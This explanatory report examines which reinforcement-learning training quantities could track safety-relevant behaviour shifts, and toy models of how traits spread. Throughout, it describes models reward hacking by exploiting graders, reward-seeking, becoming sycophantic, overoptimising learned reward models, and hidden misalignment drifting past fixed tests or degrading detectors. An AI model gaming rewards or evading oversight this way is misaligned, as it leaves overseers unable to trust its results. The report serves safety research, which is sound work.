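# Which Continuous Training Quantities to Track as Safety-Relevant Doses

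## What a training dose is, and the candidates

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Later stages shape how it uses what it learned. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics, programming and long computer tasks. It can also produce a behavioural shift, a measured change in how often the model does something relevant to safety, such as lying or cheating on a task.

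A dose variable is a training quantity that developers can raise or lower by degrees and that they track because the model's behaviour may depend on it. In RL, examples include the amount of computation, the number of updates to the model, the length of tasks, and the variety of tasks.

A training dose could help developers tell when a safety result no longer applies. They test an alignment method (a technique for making a model act as they intend) on particular models with a certain amount of training. If behaviour changes gradually with a known quantity, they can tell when a new model is outside the range they tested. Otherwise they may find out only from what the model does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing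 evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations.

### The training loop

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly ordinary run that gives a concrete example of the loop. The run started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). At each step, the software drew 512 prompts from a set of 48,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, each at most 16,384 tokens long. The attempts differed because the software picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. A grader checked each final answer and gave 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise.

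The next stage compares attempts at the same problem. The method in this run, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to make attempts with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. One such update is called a gradient step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that a clipping rule keeps any single update from moving the model too far. The updated model writes the next batch of attempts, and the loop repeats.

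During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can test like a finished model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured their model's pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. Running a test for lying or cheating every 100 steps would show how that behaviour changes during training.

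*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that because the score in this loop applies to the whole attempt, every token gets the same credit, so a shortcut that led to a high score becomes more likely along with everything else in the attempt. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of their model on coding problems, where the reward was the share of ten tests passed. A program that recognised the ten inputs and printed the expected outputs would earn full marks without solving the problem. This would be reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader. A training task that allows it is an exploitable environment. Reward hacking leaves traces in the attempt. Reward-seeking, in which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards decide its behaviour, is harder to observe, and according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, production RL increases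 it.

### Dose and response

The language of doses comes from pharmacology. In the cleanest design, an experimenter gives otherwise identical subjects different amounts of one thing and plots the response against the amount. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which the dose was synthetic training text meant to make a model less prone to misalignment later. Nine copies of a 120-billion-parameter model received between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of this text, with all other settings fixed. The smallest dose did little, and the largest doses were not the best. On questions unlike the later training data, misalignment held steady up to 750 million tokens and then rose, reaching 26% at the top dose.

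A response curve can therefore bend, and comparing one low dose with one high dose would not have shown the bend. The variable is still usable, because a developer who has the whole curve can read off where a new model falls on it.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) provides a second example of how a dose can be ill-defined. The dose was how openly harmful a fine-tuning dataset looked, and the response was how often the resulting model misbehaved on unrelated questions. The rate was near the floor for insecure code (the least explicit dataset), 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice, and 6.4% for extreme-sports advice (the most explicit). But the four datasets also differ in subject, so changing the dose changes several things at once. Some of the candidates below have the same problem.

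Of the seven candidates, two are amounts of training, two describe its composition, two describe the shape of the tasks, and one, distance from the starting model, is an effect of training.

### Amount: RL compute and gradient steps

RL compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on generating, grading and learning from attempts. Developers seldom count operations directly. They count tokens and multiply. Take a run of 2,000 steps with 512 prompts per step, 16 attempts per prompt and 8,000 tokens per attempt:

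2,000 × 512 × 16 × 8,000 ≈ 131 billion tokens

Suppose the model has 30 billion active parameters (some models use only part of their weights for any one token, and only that part counts). Generating a token costs about 2 operations per active parameter, and learning from it costs about 6, which makes 8:

131 billion × 30 billion × 8 ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations

If each attempt grows to 16,000 tokens, compute doubles to about 6.3 × 10²² while the number of steps stays at 2,000.

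The factor of 8 is the least certain part of this calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 8 for the plain loop and 10 when the software also runs every attempt through a frozen reference model to measure how far the trained model has moved from it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 10, or 12 if the software recomputes certain probabilities in a separate pass. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6. Depending on the factor, the same example run comes to between 2.4 × 10²² and 4.7 × 10²² operations.

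All of these factors hold only if the model learns from every attempt, and often it does not. When all attempts at a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes, the computation used on them produces no update. Many systems drop such groups before the learning stage. For this reason, generation took 89% of all operations in the run that *Divergent Paths* (2026) analyses, so the total was about 2.25 operations per parameter per generated token. At that ratio, the example's total falls to roughly 0.9 × 10²² operations. Grading also adds uncertainty, since published counts tend to omit it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* leaves out its calls to a judge model, although some responses needed two.

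Many groups instead report GPU-hours, the time they spent running the chips. GPU-hours convert poorly to operations, because chips spend much of an RL run waiting. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, assumes that RL uses 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35% for pretraining. An hour of RL on one H800 chip could then mean anything from 1.8 to 7.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. Khatri and colleagues put the RL stage of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 H800 hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates 6 × 10²³ operations for the RL stage of R1, a related DeepSeek model, or about 20% of pretraining. Part of the gap may be real, since the models differ, but the two figures can't be used as points on one scale.

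The step count in a training log often understates the number of gradient steps, because one logged "step" can contain several weight updates. Cheng and colleagues drew 512 prompts per step and updated the weights once for every 128, so their 200 steps were 800 gradient steps. Khatri and colleagues compared set-ups with one and with eight updates per batch. Updates also differ in size. Shen and colleagues used a learning rate (the multiplier on each weight change) ten times that of Cheng and colleagues, so a thousand steps of one run are hardly the same quantity as a thousand of the other.

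Steps and compute can grow at different rates within a single run. When Cheng and colleagues extended training from 200 to 350 steps, steps rose by 75% but compute nearly doubled, because the model's answers had been getting longer. The choice of unit can also change which of two runs has the larger dose. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and needs no gradients. Both ran for 300 iterations, so their doses were equal by that measure. Evolution strategies had the larger dose in attempts, generating 4.7 times as many, but GRPO had the larger dose in compute, using 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations.

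### Composition: reward mix and environment diversity

An outcome reward scores the final result, and a process reward scores the steps taken to reach it. The candidate dose is the share of each. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess puzzles with a pure outcome reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Their grader checked each move, but the model received a single number at the end, so checking the steps is not enough to make a reward a process reward. Cheng and colleagues rewarded code by the share of tests passed, which gives partial credit but still depends only on the finished program.

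Under GRPO, a good measure of the reward mix would be how much of the variation in reward within groups comes from each part, which developers can compute from the training logs. This would be better than using the weights they assign to each part, which can be very misleading. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only differences between attempts count. If a process score gives all 16 attempts in a group 0.9, it contributes nothing to the update, whatever its weight.

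Environment diversity is the number of different kinds of task and grader in training. The unit is close to arbitrary because somebody has to decide what makes two tasks different in kind. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on their 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. The second set has about 10% more problems but twice as many subjects. On WildGuardTest, which scores whether a model refuses the requests it should refuse, the starting model got 74.0%, the mathematics-only copy 66.3% and the mixed copy 70.6%. These are single runs, so the gap between the two trained copies may be noise. Even if it is real, the coding problems added both a new subject and a new kind of reward, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

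### Task shape: episode horizon and autonomy granted

Episode horizon is how many actions or tokens one attempt lasts before the grader scores it. Developers set a cap and the model determines the actual length, so a report should give both. Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens of reasoning and then forced the model to stop and answer. In the chess experiments, an attempt ended at the first wrong move, so the average horizon rose as the models improved, even though the settings stayed the same. Tokens and actions also measure different things, and an agent (a model that acts through tools) can start an hour-long computation with one short command.

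Autonomy granted is how much a model may do, with which tools and for how long, before a person checks or approves its actions. It is the hardest of the seven candidates to quantify. A developer can count actions or minutes between checks, or the share of actions that need approval, but there is no common unit for comparing five hours offline with five minutes with internet access. Autonomy also depends partly on how the model is used, since the same checkpoint can run under tight or loose supervision. In training, it means whatever the simulated environment permits.

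OpenAI points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each action carries an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful misstep, a task of 10 actions goes wrong about 1% of the time and a task of 1,000 actions about 63% of the time. Researchers who report only incidents per task will therefore see a strong response to horizon or autonomy even when the model's tendencies have not changed, so they also need the rate per action.

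### Effect: distance from the starting model

The seventh candidate is how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they began. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the same probability in the trained model. Then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

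where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and researchers average the result over a set of prompts. In words: take the answers the starting model would give, ask how many times more probable each was before training than after, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if nothing has changed and otherwise positive. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so in practice researchers sample some and average over those.

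KL divergence is not symmetric, and the literature uses both directions. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) puts the starting model first, as above. Shen and colleagues put the trained model first in the penalty that holds their model near its reference. The choice matters for safety. Suppose a model cheats on 0.1% of attempts before training and 50% after, and we record only whether each attempt cheats. The divergence is 0.69 (in natural-log units) with the starting model first and 2.76 with the trained model first. The second version averages over the trained model's answers, so it reacts much more strongly to a behaviour that was almost absent at the start. It also takes little extra compute during RL, because the attempts already come from the trained model and need only one extra pass through the starting model.

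The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Shenfeld and colleagues measure distance on the new task, which requires no data from older tasks. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures it on the older tasks that the model might forget. A model that cheats only on coding tasks may show no distance on a sample of medical questions. Answer length also affects the total. At 0.001 units per token, an 8,000-token answer accumulates 8 units, so per-token and per-answer figures are not comparable.

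Shenfeld and colleagues fitted curves relating this distance to forgetting, the loss of older abilities. However, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimated the distances from 100 examples and found a correlation of only 0.52. Forgetting is also a different response from lying or cheating.

### What a good dose variable should do

Regulators already use one training quantity, compute, as a warning sign. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend this use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They argue that compute tracks capability and cost, can be measured before deployment and can be verified by outsiders, but they concede that no standard method of measuring it exists. A dose variable for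 behaviour has to meet somewhat different criteria.

Developers must be able to measure a dose during the run, while they can still stop training. Steps, compute and horizon are easy to measure, and distance can be measured with some sampling.

A given dose must also mean the same thing in different runs. Steps do poorly for the reasons above. Compute does better if everyone counts it the same way, but its effect still depends on the starting model. Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and found that performance after a given amount of RL compute depended closely on how well pretraining had gone. If behaviour depends on pretraining in the same way, a safety limit stated in RL compute would need a separate value for each starting model.

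Developers should be able to change it on purpose, since otherwise they cannot tell a cause from something that merely rises alongside it. Most of the candidates are settings. Distance is an outcome, and developers can influence it only indirectly, for instance with a penalty on divergence. The settings are also entangled, as the example run shows when one input doubles and the rest stay put:

| Quantity | Attempts twice as long | Twice as many steps |
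|---|---|---|
| RL compute | doubles | doubles |
| Gradient steps | unchanged | double |
| Episode horizon | doubles | unchanged |
| Environment diversity | unchanged | unchanged |
| Outcome–process mix | unchanged | unchanged |
| Autonomy granted | rises if nobody checks midway | unchanged |
| Distance from the start | unknown until measured | unknown until measured |

A developer who sees more cheating after doubling the length of the attempts cannot tell from that run alone whether the added compute or the longer horizon caused it. A second run with the original length and twice as many steps would use the same compute and help separate the two effects.

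The hardest requirement is that the variable predict behaviour in runs not used to fit the curve. The evidence for capabilities is encouraging but falls short of this. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000, but they tested it only on the same run and on problems like those in training. Cheng and colleagues did the same with other subjects included. Their curves stayed accurate up to twice the fitted compute on mathematics, the main training subject, but were much less reliable on coding and planning. Lying and cheating are usually further from the training tasks than coding is from mathematics, so a curve that predicts test scores well may predict these behaviours badly.

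## Formal and toy models of how a trait spreads during training

Researchers can try to derive a curve from the training loop instead of fitting one to past runs. Since training reinforces attempts that score above average, a trait that tends to come with high scores, such as flattering the user, should spread even if nobody meant to reward it. Several groups have expressed this idea in equations, most of them closely related to ones from evolutionary biology. The equations give fairly definite predictions about which training quantities matter, but most tests so far have used simulations or small models.

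### The selection equation

Let p be the share of attempts that show the trait. In the simplest model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = s · p · (1 − p)

Here t is the number of gradient steps, and s, the strength of selection, is a learning rate times the average reward advantage of attempts that show the trait. The product p(1 − p) appears because selection compares attempts that show the trait with attempts that don't, so selection has no effect when every attempt shows the trait or none does.

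The equation is easier to use in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p). Their logarithm rises by s at every step, so it follows a straight line from the starting share p₀:

ln( p/(1 − p) ) = ln( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + s · t

Suppose a trait starts at 1% and s is 0.01 per step. The log-odds start at −4.60 and reach −2.20 (a share of 10%) near step 240, zero (50%) near step 460 and 2.20 (90%) near step 680. On a plot of percentages this looks like a sudden change partway through the run, although s was constant. A developer could catch the rise early, because the share would be 2.7% by step 100, and about a thousand test attempts at each checkpoint would usually be enough to tell that from 1%.

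Plain policy-gradient training starts more slowly. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL affects the outcome, analyses a toy model that chooses among a few strategies. Each strategy has an adjustable score, or logit, that sets its probability. In one update, the score moves in proportion to the strategy's advantage times the probability of sampling it, so a rare strategy gets little push however well it does. With two strategies, this adds a second factor of p(1 − p):

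dp/dt = s · p² · (1 − p)²

With the same start and s, the trait now reaches 10% near step 9,500, 50% near step 10,800 and 90% near step 12,100. The total step counts mean little because s would have a different scale in each kind of training, but the shapes of the curves can be compared. The climb from 1% to 10% takes about a third of the time to 90% under the first equation and almost four fifths under the second. The starting share also matters far more under the second equation, where starting at 0.1% instead of 1% adds about 90,000 steps, compared with about 230 under the first.

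Real runs probably fall between these cases. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of reward, which is small when a rare trait accounts for most of the differences in reward, so the division restores part of the lost push. Chance also matters early on, because with 16 attempts per prompt, a trait at 1% appears in about 15% of groups and a trait at 0.1% in fewer than 2%. For long stretches, most updates therefore carry no direct information about the trait.

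### How the mix of environments sets the direction

So far s has been a fixed number. In a real run it depends on what the environments reward. Suppose a share q of them reward the trait by an amount g, and the rest penalise it by h. Then

s = k · ( q·g − (1 − q)·h )

where k is the learning-rate factor. Selection changes sign at q = h/(g + h).

If cheating adds 0.5 to the average reward in exploitable environments and lowers it by 0.1 elsewhere, because the effort is wasted, the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If 30% of environments are exploitable and k is 0.125, s is +0.01, and a trait that starts at 1% reaches 50% after 460 steps. If 10% are exploitable, s is −0.005, and the trait falls to 0.1% over the same 460 steps. In this model, the mix of environments determines whether the trait spreads or declines, and the number of steps determines how far. A developer who tracked only steps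 would record the same dose for both runs.

A small experiment gives some support for this. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four answer options, rewarding it only for correct answers. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint from the user, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while hints had almost no effect on the other models.

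The threshold formula plausibly explains this result. If the model alone is right a share c of the time, following a correct hint gains 1 − c on average and following a wrong one loses c. The threshold is therefore c, and following hints helps on average when they are right more often than the model is. The observed tipping point was between 25%, the score for random guessing, and 50%. That would fit a weak model, although Soubki and colleagues did not set out to test the formula. The threshold also rises as the model gets better at arithmetic during training, because the model then has less to gain from hints.

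The formula assumes that one share p applies everywhere. A model that can tell exploitable environments from sound ones could learn to cheat only in the exploitable ones. The overall mix would then matter much less than how far habits carry over between environments.

### Accounting for a change between checkpoints

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Its authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework empirically across RL pipelines and models. They argue that current discussion of how trait rates change relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give people common ground for testing them. A developer who knew which pressure was spreading a misaligned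 trait could also change that pressure directly, which might work better than training against the symptoms.

Soubki and colleagues pursue a similar aim with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For each attempt, let z be its trait score and let ω be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average trait level T is then

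ΔT = Cov(ω, z) + E[ ω · Δz ]

The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when the attempts that gained probability tend to have high trait scores. The transmission term is the average change in each attempt's own score. It is zero for a trait that an observer can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It may not be zero for a trait defined by activity inside the model, because training can change how the model represents the same idea.

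For a yes-or-no trait, the selection term reduces to p(1 − p) times a gap, which is the average ω of attempts with the trait minus the average ω of those without it. The simple selection equation is the special case in which this gap stays constant. Suppose 10% of attempts show the trait, and these become 1.2 times as probable on average between two checkpoints. The rest must fall to about 0.978 times their old probability on average, so the gap is 0.222. Multiplying this gap by 0.1 × 0.9 gives a rise of two percentage points, so 12% of attempts now show the trait.

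To estimate the selection term, Soubki and colleagues sampled attempts from the earlier checkpoint, scored them for the trait and computed their probabilities under both checkpoints. In the hint experiment, the summed estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy. They also tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model over 20 steps of training on mathematics problems, having picked the features by their correlation with reward before training. In general, features with a positive correlation became more active and those with a negative correlation became less active. The estimates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes.

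That figure is less impressive than it looks because the calculation uses the later checkpoint. When transmission is zero, the equation is therefore true by definition, and only sampling error can make it fail. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts for past changes and does not forecast new ones. A forecast needs a further assumption about how the gap will develop, such as the constant s of the simple model.

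The same experiment suggests that assuming a constant s is often wrong. The features levelled off after three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving. A developer who extrapolated from the first steps would have predicted far too much change. The initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of change reasonably well but its size poorly.

The estimates may also be harder to get for long tasks. The probability of a long attempt is the product of thousands of token probabilities, so small changes per token compound, and a handful of attempts can carry nearly all the weight. Developers would need closely spaced checkpoints or would have to measure the trait directly at each one.

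### "Physics of RL" and the prediction about diversity

The selection equation treats a trait's reward advantage as given. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of reward-seeking, lets that advantage change during training. It sorts every attempt into two kinds. In a reward-seeking attempt, the model being trained reasons about how the grader will score it and acts on that reasoning. In the other kind, it uses a local skill, meaning whatever works in that environment, without thinking about reward.

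The skill gap is how much more reward the reward-seeking attempts earn than other attempts at a given moment. As in the selection equation, a positive gap makes reward-seeking more common. Learnability is how fast each kind of attempt improves with practice, and each kind gets practice in proportion to how often the model uses it. Both kinds can eventually reach the same maximum reward. Transfer is the degree to which a change in one environment carries over to others. Both habits of reasoning and skills transfer.

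In a single environment, reward-seeking competes with the local skill. Reward-seeking can win if it starts with a higher reward and the local skill improves slowly, or if both start with equal reward and reward-seeking improves faster. If the local skill reaches the maximum reward first, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading, however long training continues.

Adding environments favors skills that transfer between them. If 2% of what a model learns in each environment transfers to every other, then with 101 environments it learns three times as fast in each (1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3). If skill at working out what graders want transfers this way and local skills do not, only reward-seeking gets this speedup. The essay therefore predicts that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to outcompete local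 skills. This boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold cut in the starting rate multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

The prediction also held when the simulated environments differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another, though it still required reward-seeking to have an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as local skills. The transfer condition deserves the most scrutiny, because the prediction can reverse without it.

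Good programming habits also carry over from one coding task to another. If they carry over better than insight into graders does, diversity could favour the local skills.

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity and every attempt as either wholly reward-seeking or wholly local. It adds transfers linearly, and it assumes that getting better at a task by the local route does not improve the reward-seeking route. It also trains on all environments at once, although a trial with increasingly difficult environments led to similar conclusions.

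One commenter also wanted the toy model to account for the resources that skills take up. If reward-seeking works only on top of local skill, a model gains little by using resources for both, but if one general skill can replace hundreds of local ones, it might become dominant from almost any starting point. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across environments and is not reward-seeking, so selection for general skills need not produce an interest in graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking belongs to a family of motivations that all do about equally well in training, and that selection alone does not favour it over the others.

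The essay proposes tests on small models. Researchers would build environments with a known skill gap, fine-tune the models until reward-seeking reasoning is common enough to study, and train on each environment separately to measure transfer to the others. They would then train on larger sets of environments and check whether reward-seeking becomes dominant from a lower starting rate. Experiments that vary diversity without measuring transfer can test the prediction but not the explanation.

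### How the starting model shapes the result

In the simple selection equation, two strategies with equal rewards keep a constant ratio. In Geodesic's toy model, the ratio shifts toward the more common strategy. Both have the same advantage, but the more common one is sampled more often and so reinforced more. If two equally good strategies start at 20% and 10% of attempts and the other 70% fail, then by the time failures fall to 1%, the first makes up about 92.5% of attempts and the second 6.5%. The simple equation would give 66% and 33%.

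Geodesic applies this to a model that can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully and can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare at the start, the model learns the faithful strategy first, but with more training it switches to cheating, which gets more reward. Rare cheating at the start therefore delays the switch, and finding little cheating at one checkpoint is weak evidence about a much later one.

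When Geodesic simulated updates from small samples, runs with identical settings ended with different strategies, depending on what the model happened to try first. Larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced the spread. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports divergence in a real model. Sixty runs started from the same two-billion-parameter model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet ended with personas ranging from blissful to party loyalist. However, the model was choosing its own reward, so small early differences could reinforce themselves in a way they could not under a fixed grader.

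In another simulation, an aligned and a misaligned motive produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. The motive that is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training curves are identical whichever one does. Distance from the starting model would also be identical if measured on the training tasks, so developers would have to test the model on other tasks to see any difference. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues for intervening early for much the same reason, since a grader can reinforce only the motivations that the model tries out.

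Geodesic presents these results to build intuition and does not claim that they hold for language models. Its simulations cover only one task, so they do not model transfer between tasks, which the argument about diversity depends on.

### Drift past a fixed set of tests

In all these models a trait spreads because it earns reward. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore the possibility that an AI model becomes misaligned even if misalignment earns no reward, simply because developers keep modifying it. They start from the premise that alignment is a very specific condition, and that haphazard changes tend to disrupt such conditions. Developers correct the failures their tests detect, but the ones the tests miss remain after every round of changes. If the tests stay the same, hidden misalignment accumulates.

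They also give the best reply to this argument, which is that being misaligned while passing every test is a very specific condition too, so haphazard changes should rarely produce it. The argument works only if far more possible models are covertly misaligned than aligned, and nobody has shown that.

Two toy models illustrate how fast drift might be. One simulates 10,000 agents that differ in how likely they are to drift and how easy they are to detect. Selection removes the fast drifters first, so drift slows down, and the aligned share falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps. If it drops by 5 percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it drops by about another 5 between steps 100 and 1,000. With fewer slow drifters in the initial population, much more misalignment builds up before the slowdown.

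The second toy model uses gradient descent and includes a detector whose bias can change. Each correction pushes the model back towards alignment but also makes the detector slightly less reliable, until it scores a misaligned model as fully aligned. A large enough penalty for distorting the detector prevents this. The penalty is based on the assumption that such distortion would also damage useful abilities.

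The direct evidence for drift is weak. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and saw little drift. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either wrong or harmless in practice. The toy models still suggest tracking an easily recorded quantity, the number of times developers have trained or selected against the same test.

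### What to track, and what developers can measure

If s varies during a run, the log-odds of a trait change by the sum of s over all steps. In the selection model, this sum, the accumulated selection, is the dose. Gradient steps are a good substitute only while the reward advantage and the learning rate stay about the same. RL compute and episode horizon do not appear in the equation, although longer attempts could change the advantage, for example by giving the model more chances to cheat.

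Distance from the starting model limits how much a trait's frequency can have changed. If a trait started at 0.1% of answers and the divergence is 0.1 per answer, with the starting model as the first argument, the trait can now appear in at most about 10% of answers to the prompts used for the measurement. At a divergence of 8, which a long answer can easily reach, the limit is above 99.9%, too high to be useful. Distance also doesn't indicate whether the trait has become more or less common.

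The other inputs vary in how easily developers can obtain them:

| Input | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting share of the trait | Classify attempts by the starting model | At 0.1%, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing even one |
| Reward advantage | Compare rewards for attempts with and without the trait at the same prompt | Few groups contain both kinds while the trait is rare |
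| Share of environments that reward the trait | Audit a random sample | Auditors miss unknown flaws |
| Learnability | Follow the reward of each kind of attempt over time | The early data are sparse |
| Transfer | Train on some environments and test on others | It takes separate runs |
| Selection against a fixed test | Keep a count | Informal choices between checkpoints go unrecorded |

The reward advantage looks like the most useful of these. Developers already store the rewards, so the extra work is classifying the attempts, and they can use a positive advantage as a warning while the trait is still rare. But the classifier has to be reliable. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary attempts and the trait occurs in only 0.1%, false flags will outnumber real cases by about ten to one. For reward-seeking, the classifier would have to rely on the model's written reasoning or internal activity,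 because the actions may look the same whether or not the model is seeking reward.

*Physics of RL* is pessimistic about starting with existing production runs, because researchers could not check the paper's assumptions one at a time in those runs. It recommends first measuring skill gaps, learnability and transfer in small models, then looking for the same quantities in frontier runs.

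## Experiments on steps, compute and distance from the starting model

Steps, compute and distance are easier to record than the reward advantage of a trait, and researchers have plotted training outcomes against all three. The most thorough work on distance comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human comparisons of pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then use RL to train the language model to score well with the reward model. Because the reward model only imitates human judgement, the language model can learn to score higher while its answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking where the flaw is in a learned grader.

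### The overoptimisation experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

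The experiments used two methods, RL and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the distribution of kept answers differs from the starting model's distribution by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, with the optimised model as the first argument, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

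RL: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Each method has its own values of the constants a and b. Roughly, a is the gain per unit of distance, and b is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues suspect that b mostly reflects the proxy's unreliable scores on answers unlike any in its training data. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting model, because its slope there is infinite.

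The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6). They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10), and the formula predicted the new results well.

### Where the curves peak

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For RL, the slope is a − b − b · log d, which gives

d\* = exp(a/b − 1), with a peak gain of b · d\*

For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b · d, which gives

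d\* = a/(2b), with a peak gain of a²/(4b)

If a = 1 and b = 0.3, the RL curve peaks at a distance of about 10.3 (a KL of about 106), with a gain of 3.1. The gain falls back to zero at a distance of about 28 (a KL of about 786). With the same two values, the best-of-n curve peaks at a KL of only 2.8, which takes about 43 samples per prompt. The two formulas therefore behave very differently, but this comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the constants for the two methods come from separate fits.

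The RL peak is quite flat. At c times the best distance, the gain is c · (1 − log c) times its maximum, whatever a and b are. Stopping at half the best KL therefore gives about 5% less than the maximum gain, and stopping at twice gives about 8% less.

Finding the peak is harder because its KL depends exponentially on a/b. The peak is at a KL of 403 if b is 0.25, 106 if b is 0.3, and 41 if b is 0.35. A developer who estimated b as 0.25 when it was really 0.3 would train far past the peak and keep only about 65% of the available gain.

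The same curve also describes how the gold score changes with steps, at least within one run. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. If the gold score peaked at step 1,000, then by the formula the whole gain would be gone near step 2,700.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, the gold scores of language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, but the researchers tried only these two sizes.

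A penalty on KL did not help either. With the penalty, training settled at a smaller distance from the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Replacing the reward model during training should do more. Suppose developers divide training into k stages of equal distance and start each stage with a reward model trained on fresh data. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the curve becomes

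R(d) = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

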